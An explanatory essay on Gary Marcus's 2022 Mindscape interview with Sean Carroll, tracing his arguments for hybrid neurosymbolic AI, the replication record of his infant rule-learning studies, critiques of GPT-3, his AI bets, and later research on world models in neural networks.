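# Gary Marcus's Mindscape interview with Sean Carroll on rebooting AI

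## Marcus's ideas before the interview, 1993 to 2021

*Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense* is an 84-minute episode of *Mindscape*, the podcast of the physicist Sean Carroll. Carroll released it as episode 184 on 14 February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared. His guest, Gary Marcus, is a cognitive scientist who took his doctorate at MIT, taught psychology at New York University and founded two companies, Geometric Intelligence and Robust.AI. The two discuss why AI had become so good at some tasks, such as playing Go and labelling photographs, but remained poor at understanding ordinary situations, and whether more of the same methods could close the gap. Marcus thought those methods could not close it alone. Much of what he told Carroll comes from *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, but the core of the argument is much older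 and began with the study of children.

### Deep learning, symbols and hybrids

Deep learning means training networks of many layers of simple units by adjusting the strengths of their connections, called weights, to reduce error on examples. For instance, if a connection multiplies its input by a weight of 0.5, and a training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 3, the connection gives 1, which is too low, so training raises the weight a little. A real network repeats this over many examples and millions or billions of weights. In the basic form, the multilayer perceptron, inputs feed a hidden layer of units, which feeds the outputs. Marcus told Carroll that the mathematics had been around for decades, but that chips made for video games could now do the calculations in parallel and the internet supplied enormous numbers of examples.

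Symbol manipulation means computing with explicit variables and with rules that apply to every value of a variable, as in algebra or an ordinary computer program. Marcus's example is y = x + 2. Anyone who has the rule can work out y for any x, even one they have never seen before. In his account, a deep learning system depends instead on similarity to what it has already seen. It does well within its training distribution, the range of cases its training examples represent, and much less well when it has to extrapolate beyond that range.

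A hybrid system, also called neurosymbolic, combines the two. Marcus counts AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, as a hybrid because it combines neural networks with a conventional search through possible moves. He complained to Carroll that people in the field misrepresent him as "that symbolic guy", when he thinks neither approach is enough by itself.

### From verbs to infants

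Carroll raised the English past tense, the example that Marcus started from. Most verbs follow the rule of adding *-ed*, which also works on new verbs, so *podcast* becomes *podcasted*. Irregular verbs don't follow the rule, but many of them resemble one another (*sing* and *sang*, *ring* and *rang*), and a memory that works by similarity can handle them. Marcus said that his 1993 dissertation was about this kind of split system, with a rule for regular verbs and association for irregular ones.

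The split was contested from the beginning. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland had trained a single network to produce both regular and irregular past tenses without a separate rule, and psychologists argued for years over whether it succeeded. Marcus's side held that such networks handle irregular verbs well and regular verbs badly. He told Carroll that the same issues came back when people asked what deep learning could do.

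Verbs are awkward evidence, though, because a child has heard thousands of them before anyone runs a test. Marcus (1999), writing in *Science* with S. Vijayan, S. Bandi Rao and P. M. Vishton, avoided that problem by using an artificial language to test whether seven-month-old infants can learn an abstract rule as well as statistical patterns. Earlier work had already shown that infants of about that age track such patterns, for example how often one syllable follows another.

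In the first experiment, 16 infants each heard a two-minute stream of three-syllable "sentences". Half heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and the others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The test sentences used only new syllables, so the infants couldn't rely on statistics about which syllable follows which. For example, "wo fe wo" fits ABA and "wo fe fe" fits ABB. Each infant sat on a parent's lap while a light flashed beside a loudspeaker that repeated one test sentence, and an observer timed how long the infant kept looking at the light. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them. On average they looked for 6.3 seconds when the sentence fit the pattern they had learned and 9.0 seconds when it broke it, and 15 of the 16 showed this difference.

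Two further experiments, again with 16 infants each, ruled out simpler explanations. One changed the syllables so infants could not succeed by tracking a sequence of sound features, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants (5.6 seconds against 7.35). The other compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, so infants could not tell them apart just by noticing one (6.4 seconds against 8.5). Marcus and his co-authors concluded that infants have at least two learning tools, one that tracks statistics and one that manipulates variables, using rules such as "the first item is the same as the third".

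They also ran the task on a simple recurrent network, a common kind of neural network for sequences. It failed because it adjusted the weights for each word independently, so training on "ga" and "ti" taught it nothing about "wo". In a footnote milder than Marcus's later reputation, they wrote that the problem "is not with neural networks per se" but with the popular designs, which had no explicit way to represent variables.

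Neural-network modellers replied almost at once. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) covers about a dozen of the models that followed. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman made the most telling objection, which was that the network in the *Science* paper started with no prior experience, whereas a seven-month-old has been listening to speech since birth. They first trained a network on 120 syllables to report whether each syllable was the same as the one before, then trained it to tell ABA from ABB. On new syllables, its output was close to 0 for both ABA sentences (0.004 and 0.008) and much higher for the ABB ones (0.853 and 0.622), so it could separate the patterns without any built-in rule.

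Marcus answered that the network had been given the rule indirectly. The training signal in the first stage was "if X equals Y then 1, else 0", and the network also saw labelled examples of both patterns, while the infants heard only one and got no feedback. Alhama and Zuidema partly agree with each side. They argue that a training signal that can be written as a rule does not make the network a rule-follower, but that it remains unclear where an infant would get such a signal. They also point out a weakness in the experiment that both camps had mostly overlooked. Longer looking shows that infants can tell two patterns apart, but not that they have learned the rule the experimenters had in mind. They conclude that the dispute was still open after twenty years.

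By then the finding was in some doubt. In *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023) repeated the second experiment as closely as they could, using the original recordings and testing 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked about as long at sentences that fit the pattern (6.52 seconds) as at sentences that broke it (6.60 seconds). The journal accepted the paper on 1 February 2022, thirteen days before Carroll released the episode in which Marcus cites the infant work as proof that people can do abstraction at seven months.

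Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger test, *ManyBabies 3*, with 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories. They analysed data from 650 of the infants and found no effect of the pattern on looking time. In their Bayesian analysis, the data were about 30 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one, and 30 of the 31 samples showed no effect on their own. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring attention made no difference. One laboratory mistakenly played the training stream for four minutes instead of two, but the longer exposure did not produce an effect either.

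The original result could still be right, because nobody has yet played the original sounds to a large group of English-learning seven-month-olds. The Dutch team used those sounds, but they are English syllables and most of the infants were growing up with Dutch. Visser and colleagues recorded new syllables that work across many languages, and only 19 of their infants matched the original study in age, language and procedure. But a rule over variables is supposed to work with any syllables an infant can tell apart, so an effect that appeared only with one set of recordings would be hard to call algebra. A 2019 meta-analysis had found a positive average effect across 91 studies, but it was far smaller than in the *Science* paper, and there were signs that failed attempts had gone unpublished.

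Visser and colleagues' result weakens Marcus's best evidence that infants can learn rules in their first year. It also removes some support for the idea that minds need innate knowledge, meaning structure they have before they learn from experience. It does not undermine his observations that older children and adults apply rules to cases they have never met and that a particular kind of network failed to do so. Visser and colleagues say their result does not settle whether networks without symbols can account for rule learning.

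### *Rebooting AI*

Marcus set out the argument about variables at length in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) and then, by his own account, drifted away from AI because he found it uninspiring. He came back because Watson, an IBM system, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, which he had not expected. Deep learning took off around the same time, and he told Carroll his reaction was "I've seen this movie before". He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and in 2018 published a long critique of deep learning.

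Marcus and Davis turned that criticism into a book for general readers, *Rebooting AI*, which Pantheon published on 10 September 2019. Davis, a professor at New York University, had spent his career studying common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, space, time, causes and people's purposes that people rarely state.

Their central claim is that AI's successes had come in closed systems with fixed rules, but the real world is not such a system. In Go, the board size and rules never change, so a program can play itself millions of times and collect as much data as it needs for free. The games it learns from are also the same kind as the games it will later play. In the real world, collecting data takes money or time, and situations arise that were not in the training set. Marcus's favourite illustration, from an earlier article with Davis, is a picture of a robot in a tree, sawing off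 the branch that holds it up. Nobody wants a robot to learn to avoid this by falling repeatedly.

*Rebooting AI* argues that people think AI is further along than it is partly because humans did not evolve to tell minds from machines, and readily credit a computer with beliefs and understanding when it behaves a little like a person. Marcus and Davis call this the gullibility gap, and they later made the same complaint about GPT-3, the large language model that Carroll asks about in the interview. People also mistake progress on an easy problem for progress on a hard one. The *New York Journal of Books* review quotes the book's warning that to extrapolate from one aspect of cognition to all of them "is to succumb to the illusion of progress". Another mistake is to assume that a system that works some of the time needs only a bit more effort to work all of the time. The book counters this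 with photographs of a turtle and a foam-covered baseball, which image classifiers mistook for a rifle and an espresso.

That last mistake is where trust comes in. In *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019), a newspaper article that came out four days before the book, Marcus and Davis listed Tesla cars on Autopilot that had crashed into stopped vehicles, and an Amazon face-recognition system that compared the members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and found 28 matches, all of them false. Their remedy has two main parts. One is ordinary engineering discipline, which they described in InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI* as the care that keeps bridges from falling down and toasters from catching fire. The other is common sense. (They wanted regulation too.)

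A toaster can be perfectly trustworthy without understanding anything, because an engineer can list nearly everything that will ever happen to it. Nobody can do that for a household robot, so the robot needs understanding to be trustworthy. Hence the book's line that "the cure for risky AI is better AI". In a cartoon in the book, someone tells a robot to put away everything in the living room, and it saws up the couch to make it fit. No safety test would have included that case. A robot waiter, an example from the InfoQ interview, should know, without being told, not to hand a guest a broken glass.

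Marcus and Davis offer a list of requirements for AI programs more than a design. They want programs to start with knowledge of the basic properties of time, space and causality, and probably something about physical objects and people. Programs should also represent concepts explicitly and reason about the relations between them. They should draw on one general body of knowledge for many tasks instead of learning each task from scratch, and add to it by watching the world and acting in it.

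The *New York Journal of Books* review was mostly favourable. The reviewer accepted the argument that narrow successes do not add up to general intelligence, and compared the authors' caution to that of the complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman, who stresses how many unforeseeable possibilities each invention opens. But the reviewer complained that the authors ignore the ways people abuse AI. That seems a little harsh, because when InfoQ asked the authors about their concerns, they began with criminals, terrorists and authoritarian governments, though they added that their largest worry was that AI's benefits would never arrive.

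A sharper criticism came from Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher, who found the book light in *a short note on "Rebooting AI" by Marcus & Davis*. Many of the failures it presents as surprising were discovered by machine-learning researchers, who were already trying to fix them. Others came from Marcus and Davis's own experiments with products and demos, and Cho disliked seeing a scientific argument rest on a few hand-picked cases. He also found no verified or even verifiable way to do the rebooting, only many phrases such as "seems to" and "will need to". He admitted that he had only looked through the book quickly on a flight, and he still recommended it to his parents, though not to his colleagues.

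Cho's last objection matters most. Even if a list of failures shows that deep learning is missing something, it doesn't show that the missing thing is symbols. To show that, someone has to build a hybrid that works on open-ended problems. Two and a half years later, Marcus was still recommending hybrids to Carroll, and said they would combine the two approaches "in ways that we haven't really even figured out yet".

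## The argument in the interview, February 2022

Marcus told Carroll that how fast AI is progressing depends on what one measures. He said progress had been exponential or faster in board games and real but patchy in vision. He saw almost no progress in language understanding and reasoning, and thought nobody knew how to make any.

Vision shows what he meant by patchy. A program can label the objects in a room, but Marcus, looking at Carroll's room over a video call, could also tell that the paper on top of a stack of books was not about to float away. He described a system that confidently called an overturned vehicle on a snowy road a snowplow, because a vehicle on a snowy road often is one. (He remembered a fire truck, but it seems to be the school bus pictured in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), a long paper he wrote two years earlier.)

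A failure like that could have many causes, so Marcus likes to make his point with a task small enough to follow by hand.

### Copying a number

The task is to learn the identity function, which returns its input. In the 2020 version, Marcus gives a multilayer perceptron four training examples, 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, each paired with itself. People quickly see that the rule is to copy the input. The network gets these four right and copies some new numbers correctly, but not those that end in 1.

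| New input | Typical person | Typical network |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 1100 | 1100 | 1100 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus traces the failure to the way training adjusts weights. The change in a weight is the product of a small step size, the error at the unit the weight feeds, and the value of the input it comes from:

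change in weight = step size × error × input

With a step size of 0.1 and an error of 0.5, a weight from an input of 1 changes by 0.05, but a weight from an input of 0 does not change, however large the error. All four training examples end in 0, so the weights leaving the last input keep their random starting values. The last output should also be 0 in every example, so training pushes it towards 0 whatever the other digits are. The network therefore learns nothing about how to handle a 1 in the last place.

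The other three outputs have learned to copy, but that doesn't help, because the weights feeding each output change only in response to that output's own error. Adding hidden layers doesn't help either, since the final step to each output is still learned separately.

Carroll pointed out that the network had not, strictly speaking, made a mistake. "Copy the input" fits all four examples, but so does "copy the first three digits and end in 0". Marcus was delighted, and said nobody had asked him about this in 30 years, though he had made the point in his own papers. Any set of examples fits many rules. For example, 2, 4, 6, 8 need not continue with 10. He answered that people, unlike the network, look for a tendency that holds across a whole class of items, and that in language this very often works. Someone who hears that an object is a "blicket" can immediately ask what two blickets cost.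 He cited his infant experiments as evidence that even babies generalize this way. The later replications make the claim about babies doubtful, but adults plainly do generalize this way.

In light of that exchange, the example shows a problem with which rule the network learns in training. As Marcus's chapter says, the same network could copy any number with the right weights. Answering him therefore requires a network that learns the rule people would guess from the same examples.

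### Networks that make the human bet

In *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018), Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues found four ways to solve a five-digit version of the task. One swaps the coding, so that the digit 0 goes in as the number 1 and the last input is always on during training. They call this "a cheap hack". A more general solution is convolution, a design from image recognition in which the network uses the same small set of weights at every position, so what it learns about copying the first digit also applies to the last.

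In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) trained an ordinary network and a convolutional one on the even numbers from 0 to 30 and tested them on the odd numbers. The ordinary network copied 12% of the odd numbers correctly, and the convolutional one copied all of them correctly. Convolution dates from 1980, almost two decades before Marcus posed the problem.

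So neural networks can do this. But the result also supports Marcus's argument, because the researchers knew that the rule was the same at every position and built that in. In 2020, Marcus had praised convolution as innate structure that had proved enormously valuable. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) found that convolutional networks of up to ten layers could learn to copy from a single example, while fully connected ones could not learn it reliably from 60,000. The trouble isn't limited to digits that never vary. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) describes networks trained to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5, whose errors rose steeply outside that range.

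Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, reply with an approach that needs less built-in structure. They agree that networks fail on Marcus's kind of input, and prove why, but they attribute the failure to how the input represents each item. If each item has its own on-off unit, a new item switches on a unit whose weights have never changed. If each item is instead a list of random numbers, every unit is active for every item, so training adjusts all the weights.

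They gave a network pairs of such lists and trained it to classify each pair as the same or different. It beat chance on entirely new items almost at once but needed more than 1,000 examples to become nearly perfect. They also show a simple solution, in which the hidden units compute a − b and b − a for each pair of corresponding numbers in the two lists and set negative results to zero. If the lists are identical, every result is zero. If one list has 0.8 where the other has 0.5, then 0.3 is left over, and the network can classify the lists as different. This works for any values of a and b.

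Geiger and colleagues take this result as evidence that aspects of symbolic reasoning can emerge from learning alone. Marcus's chapter had already argued that a network whose weights copy any input implements an algebraic rule rather than eliminating it. If so, the two sides partly agree about what the network does, but disagree about whether someone has to build the rule in. Geiger and colleagues have the stronger case on that point, at least for sameness, though people need far fewer than 1,000 examples.

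*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) went further, using a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3. Lake and Baroni taught 25 people a small invented language from 14 examples. For instance, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. People then interpreted new combinations correctly 80.7% of the time. The network first practised on 100,000 similar small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar, and then scored 82.4% on the same test.

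This is a strong reply, because nobody built symbolic machinery into the network. But the network got everything wrong on a standard test that required longer outputs than those in training. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the words and combinations are new. Marcus's problem now applies to unfamiliar kinds of task rather than unfamiliar examples.

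Some of his defenders would not accept any such result as an answer. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) argues that a trained network holds a record of outcomes, whereas algebra holds an operation, so a larger model that handles more invented verbs "answers a question Marcus was not asking". This defence protects his theory, but not his claim to Carroll that these systems fail when a car meets an unforeseen snowy street. That claim is about behaviour, so better behaviour would count against it.

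### The case against GPT-3

Carroll asked about GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020. A large language model like this takes some text, gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Marcus called GPT-3 "the mother of auto-complete". He agreed that it was astonishingly grammatical and could continue a film script with the same characters and format, but he thought it did not understand any of what it wrote.

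Marcus's main example came from an article he wrote with Davis. The prompt describes someone thirsty who doesn't have enough grape juice, finds some cranberry juice, sniffs it and pours it into a glass. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and then dies, although mixing the two juices is harmless. Marcus said that words about dying often follow words about sniffing and thirst in the text GPT-3 learned from. Carroll liked his comparison of GPT-3 to a man who won a French Scrabble tournament by memorising words without speaking French.

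The juice example makes a good story, but it is limited evidence. It is one hand-picked output, the kind of case that Cho had objected to in *Rebooting AI*, and one would need many such prompts to know how often GPT-3 goes wrong. GPT-3 was also continuing a story, and a character who stops to sniff a drink may well be in a story about poison. That doesn't really answer Marcus's complaint, which is that GPT-3 models how people use words and not what happens to people who drink juice.

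In his other example, Marcus asked GPT-3 if it was a computer and then if it was a person, and it answered yes to both. "It doesn't remember", he said. Carroll had given up the idea of interviewing GPT-3 on the podcast because it had no memory of the previous question.

Taken literally, this is wrong. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 English words, so it could use earlier questions and answers if the software sent them along with the new question. It lost anything that no longer fitted in this context window, and it kept nothing from one conversation to the next. But two short questions fit easily, so a lack of space can't explain the contradiction. Either the software sent each question separately, or GPT-3 contradicted its first answer even though that answer was in its input.

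The second possibility is closer to Marcus's argument. He thought GPT-3 lacked a world model, meaning an internal representation of things, their properties and how they change, which a system can update and reason over. For example, someone who hears that two books were put on an empty shelf, and then another, pictures a shelf with three. Marcus had given GPT-2, the previous model, a similar problem, in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 answered seventeen. Google's chatbot Meena named Avenged Sevenfold as both its favourite and least favourite band within one short conversation.

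Carroll asked why researchers couldn't just add memory. Marcus replied that there was nothing to connect it to. A programmer can query a database for the number of people of a certain age, but nobody could query GPT-3 for the people mentioned in the text it was generating and the claims made about them. He thought no one could build an interface for this, "because it isn't there".

That last step is weaker than the rest, because Marcus was judging from GPT-3's design and outputs without examining its internal activity. GPT-3 had no list of facts that a programmer could look up, and its answers were often inconsistent, but a network can hold information in a form that nobody has yet learned to read.

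### Were the successes hybrids?

Marcus told Carroll that deep learning also got too much credit for its successes, because several of the most famous were really hybrids.

AlphaGo fits that description well. Its search builds a tree of possible moves and replies, and its neural networks evaluate the positions. Marcus notes that the networks play worse without the search. OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube is an even clearer case. Deep learning controlled the fingers, but an ordinary symbolic program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out which face to turn. According to Marcus, the paper announcing the hand uses the word "neural" 13 times and never uses "symbolic".

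AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a more doubtful case. Marcus said it contains careful, structured representations of three-dimensional geometry. That makes it a good example of innate knowledge, but building geometry into a network is not the same as adding a program that applies rules to variables.

His last example was a symbolic system's victory in a contest on the dungeon game NetHack at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers likewise reported that symbolic programs beat deep learning by a large margin, but added that no entry came close to winning the game itself. The result shows that researchers had dismissed symbols too early. It is weaker evidence about hybrids, since the winner relied on hand-written rules instead of combining them with deep learning.

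So Marcus was right about AlphaGo and the Rubik's cube, and right that press coverage tended to leave out the symbolic part. However, these are all narrow tasks, and in the two clear hybrids people already knew what the symbolic part should do. OpenAI, for example, could use a cube-solving algorithm written long before, but there was no such algorithm for understanding a conversation.

The term "hybrid" could also be stretched to cover anything that works. Marcus partly guards against this by proposing a test. If researchers take apart a successful network and find components that correspond to variables and operations on them, he would count that as a win for symbols too, and if they find nothing of the kind, as a defeat for symbol manipulation. The test is fair but hard to carry out.

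### What to build in

Carroll suggested that a champion Go program would struggle if someone changed the rules slightly, and Marcus largely agreed. A pure deep learning system that played the video game Breakout at a superhuman level did much worse when researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. Marcus thought people cope with such changes because they understand the situation, and that to do the same, a machine would need some knowledge before it starts learning.

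Marcus compared his view to Immanuel Kant's. He said a machine should start, at a minimum, with the knowledge that space, time and causality exist and that objects endure. It can learn the rest within that framework. Without it, he said, a system ends up in "correlation soup", as GPT-3 had, and can't detect the inconsistency in being a computer one moment and a person the next. He guessed that people have at least a dozen such innate abilities, but admitted that nobody knows. He stressed that something can be innate even if an animal could have learned it. His example was a baby ibex on a mountainside, which can't safely learn the physics of slopes by trial and error.

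With Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue, Marcus had tried to write some of this knowledge down as logical statements, for example that two objects can't occupy the same space and that a closed container completely surrounds a cavity. None of the statements is about kettles, but Marcus hoped a robot could use such statements to work out how an unfamiliar kettle with a hidden spout pours. He knew of no system that could learn them on its own.

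The largest attempt to supply them by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984. Over thousands of person-years, Lenat's team has entered facts about psychology, economics, biology and much else in precise logical form. In Marcus's favourite demonstration, based on *Romeo and Juliet*, Cyc can infer what Juliet believes will happen when she drinks the potion that fakes her death. To do this, it has to keep track of what each character knows at each moment. Marcus told Carroll that nothing in deep learning could do anything like it.

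But Cyc worked from a version of the story that people had already translated into logic, not from the play itself. Marcus conceded that a sceptic would say Lenat had "left out the whole problem". He was a little more optimistic, and thought Lenat had left out a huge problem but shown that another part was solvable. That is true, but the missing part, turning ordinary language into a usable representation, is much of what Marcus meant by understanding. He still thought the project was right but had perhaps started too early, before there were good tools for handling statistics about what is typical.

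The best-known argument against this approach is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He says researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which are then overtaken by simpler methods with more computing power. Carroll made a version of this argument when he said Go programs did better without human tricks. Marcus agreed about Go, stressing "right now", but added that even there the designers had built in the fact that rotating the board changes nothing important.

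Marcus's full reply is in the 2020 paper. He says Sutton's examples come from closed domains, such as games, speech recognition and labelling objects, while common sense is open-ended. He adds that innate structure makes learning easier because it narrows the possibilities a system has to consider. The second point is sound, and the copying experiments support it. The first is less convincing, because labelling objects hardly looks like a closed domain when Marcus himself complains that vision systems keep meeting unusual cases, such as overturned vehicles on snowy roads.

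Sutton and Marcus also classify AI methods differently. Sutton counts search as a general method that improves with computing power, so AlphaGo, which Marcus claims as a success for hybrids, also supports Sutton's view. Their real disagreement, over Cyc and the kettle, is about whether people need to supply knowledge about the everyday world. Marcus told Carroll that GPT-3 was a brilliant if unintentional experiment on whether a machine could learn everything from words, and that the answer was no.

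## How the technical claims have fared, 2022 to 2026

### Walls and hurdles

Less than a month after the episode, Marcus published his case against scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). Scaling means making a network and its training data larger while keeping much the same design. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that this improved language models predictably. Each tenfold increase in the number of weights cut the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, by about 16%. Marcus objected that predicting words is not understanding them, and that a trend can stop. He cited work at DeepMind and Google in which scaling models beyond the size of GPT-3 improved their fluency much more than their truthfulness and common sense.

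In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that critics had been declaring obstacles insurmountable since the 1960s, and that researchers had overcome each one. They agreed that human-like AI must manipulate symbols and that scaling alone would not produce it. But they thought a network could learn to manipulate symbols from examples, without having the skill built in. They also thought the skill comes in degrees, so a model that makes mistakes may have learned it imperfectly.

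In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus answered that he had argued only that deep learning was the wrong tool for jobs such as reasoning, and had never predicted an end to all progress. He said he had not denied that a system might learn to manipulate symbols. If one did, he wrote, "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid", but he saw no sign of it yet. Minerva, Google's best mathematical model at the time, scored 50% on a hard high school exam but struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.

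Browning and LeCun were right about the hurdles. From late 2024, companies used reinforcement learning to train language models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and the models became far better at mathematics and programming. This training went beyond scaling, so its success does not refute Marcus's narrower claim that scaling would not lead to AGI, which he later told Communications of the ACM was the subject of the essay. But these reasoning models are neural networks that learned from examples, and few readers of an essay with that title would have expected them within three years.

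### Retesting the failures

In *My Bet*, a June 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tested an improved version of GPT-3 on prompts from Marcus's collection that GPT-2 and the earlier GPT-3 had failed. It got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked, and Alexander gave it 4.5 out of 6 on the GPT-3 prompts. It gave three as the total of two trophies plus one, where GPT-2 had given five. It also completed a story about a person who mixed grape juice into cranberry juice by having the person take a sip to check the taste, whereas the earlier GPT-3 had the person die.

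Alexander argued that Marcus's examples couldn't show that something essential was missing if the next model got them right, though he did not conclude that GPT-3 was truly intelligent. He had also bet a reader that image generators would soon overcome similar mistakes, and he later declared on Astral Codex Ten that he had won.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the systems were more likely to answer correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change" because they still had no model of the world. Davis noticed that Alexander had retested only the failures. Suppose an old and a new model each get 50 of 100 questions right, and luck decides which ones. The new model will get about 25 of the old model's 50 failures right, which looks like a big improvement. It will also fail about 25 questions that the old one got right, but retesting only the failures won't show this.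 When Davis reran the full set of questions, he found a much smaller improvement and some backsliding.

Davis also tried the newly popular technique of adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt. He asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and GPT-3 reasoned its way to nine months. The example was fair criticism at the time, but the technique was a good idea, and later reasoning models are trained to do much the same thing.

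Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he asked why improvement should stop short of human level. He had given a five-year-old the same questions as GPT-3, and the child scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. He argued that it would be odd to say the child had no world model. Alexander gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning.

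### Five tasks for 2029

Examples go out of date so fast that it helps to know what Marcus would have counted as proof that he was wrong. At the end of May 2022, he published *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, an open letter to Musk, who expected AGI by 2029. Marcus listed five things that he said AI would not be able to do in 2029, and offered to bet $100,000. Musk would win if AI could do at least three.

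| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives | Models can process long videos and discuss them, but are less reliable with images than with text |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Models can take in a whole novel and discuss it; how reliably is open to dispute |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | Robots have done simple chores in unfamiliar homes, which is far short of cooking |
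| Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines for a non-expert | Models write long programs, but not reliably without bugs |
| Turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check | Models have formalized very difficult proofs, but nobody has shown that they can do it for any proof |

Marcus's prediction about novels is probably the closest to being proved wrong. A 100,000-word book was far too long for GPT-3's context window, regardless of how well the model understood text, but current models can fit several such books in theirs. His prediction about cooking looks the safest, since cooking requires a capable robot as well as a capable model.

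Programming has changed the most in daily life. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, describes the end of almost four decades of writing code by hand, in late 2025, after which AI wrote all the code. That doesn't meet Marcus's standard, though, because someone who has programmed for decades is not a non-expert, and the code is not necessarily free of bugs. (Human programmers don't reliably write 10,000 lines without bugs either.)

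In the proof task, an AI that is supposed to translate a proof can produce a different one, and the computer's check then doesn't verify the original. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises an October 2026 paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about an OpenAI result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI had released a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The October paper showed that the two do not correspond.

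In June 2024 Marcus added the requirement that a single system do at least three of the tasks. In December 2024 he made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, which include all of the original five except cooking. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Marcus and Brundage also made the proof task more definite. The AI must now translate 20 out of 20 papers, all resting on mathematics that existing formal libraries cover or nearly cover.

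### Othello and orbits

Marcus blamed these failures on the lack of a world model. For the same reason, he had told Carroll that nobody could build an interface to GPT-3's representation of a situation. In October 2022, *Emergent World Representations*, by Kenneth Li and colleagues, presented such an interface for a much smaller network.

Researchers trained a small GPT on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. The network was given only lists of moves, never the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next move. It predicted an illegal move about 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because the network did almost as well on games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training.

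Li and colleagues then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to work out from the first network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. It was right for more than 98% of squares. But a probe might pick up information that the network never uses. To rule that out, they changed the activity so that the probe read a slightly different board, for example with one disc flipped. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

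The Othello result is good evidence that training on sequences alone can produce a simple world model, which Marcus had thought impossible. But Othello is a closed system with fixed rules, the kind in which he always expected deep learning to do well.

Planets are a harder test, which Carroll more or less suggested in the interview. He compared deep learning to Johannes Kepler, who worked out the shapes of the planets' orbits from observations decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force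 is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula they found looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed from one set of solar systems to another.

Carroll's comparison to Kepler was apt, except that Kepler's laws were the same for every planet. Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello, and found that they tended to track which moves were legal more than the exact board. Together the two papers suggest that a network learns as much about the world as its predictions require. Legal moves in Othello depend on nearly the whole board, so the network has to represent much of it. A planet's next position follows closely from its last few, so a network can predict it without learning any general concept of force. Marcus was wrong that the networks have no model of the world, but right that accurate predictions don't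 guarantee an accurate model.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The question came up again with reasoning models. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested these models on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for 3 discs and 1,023 for 10.

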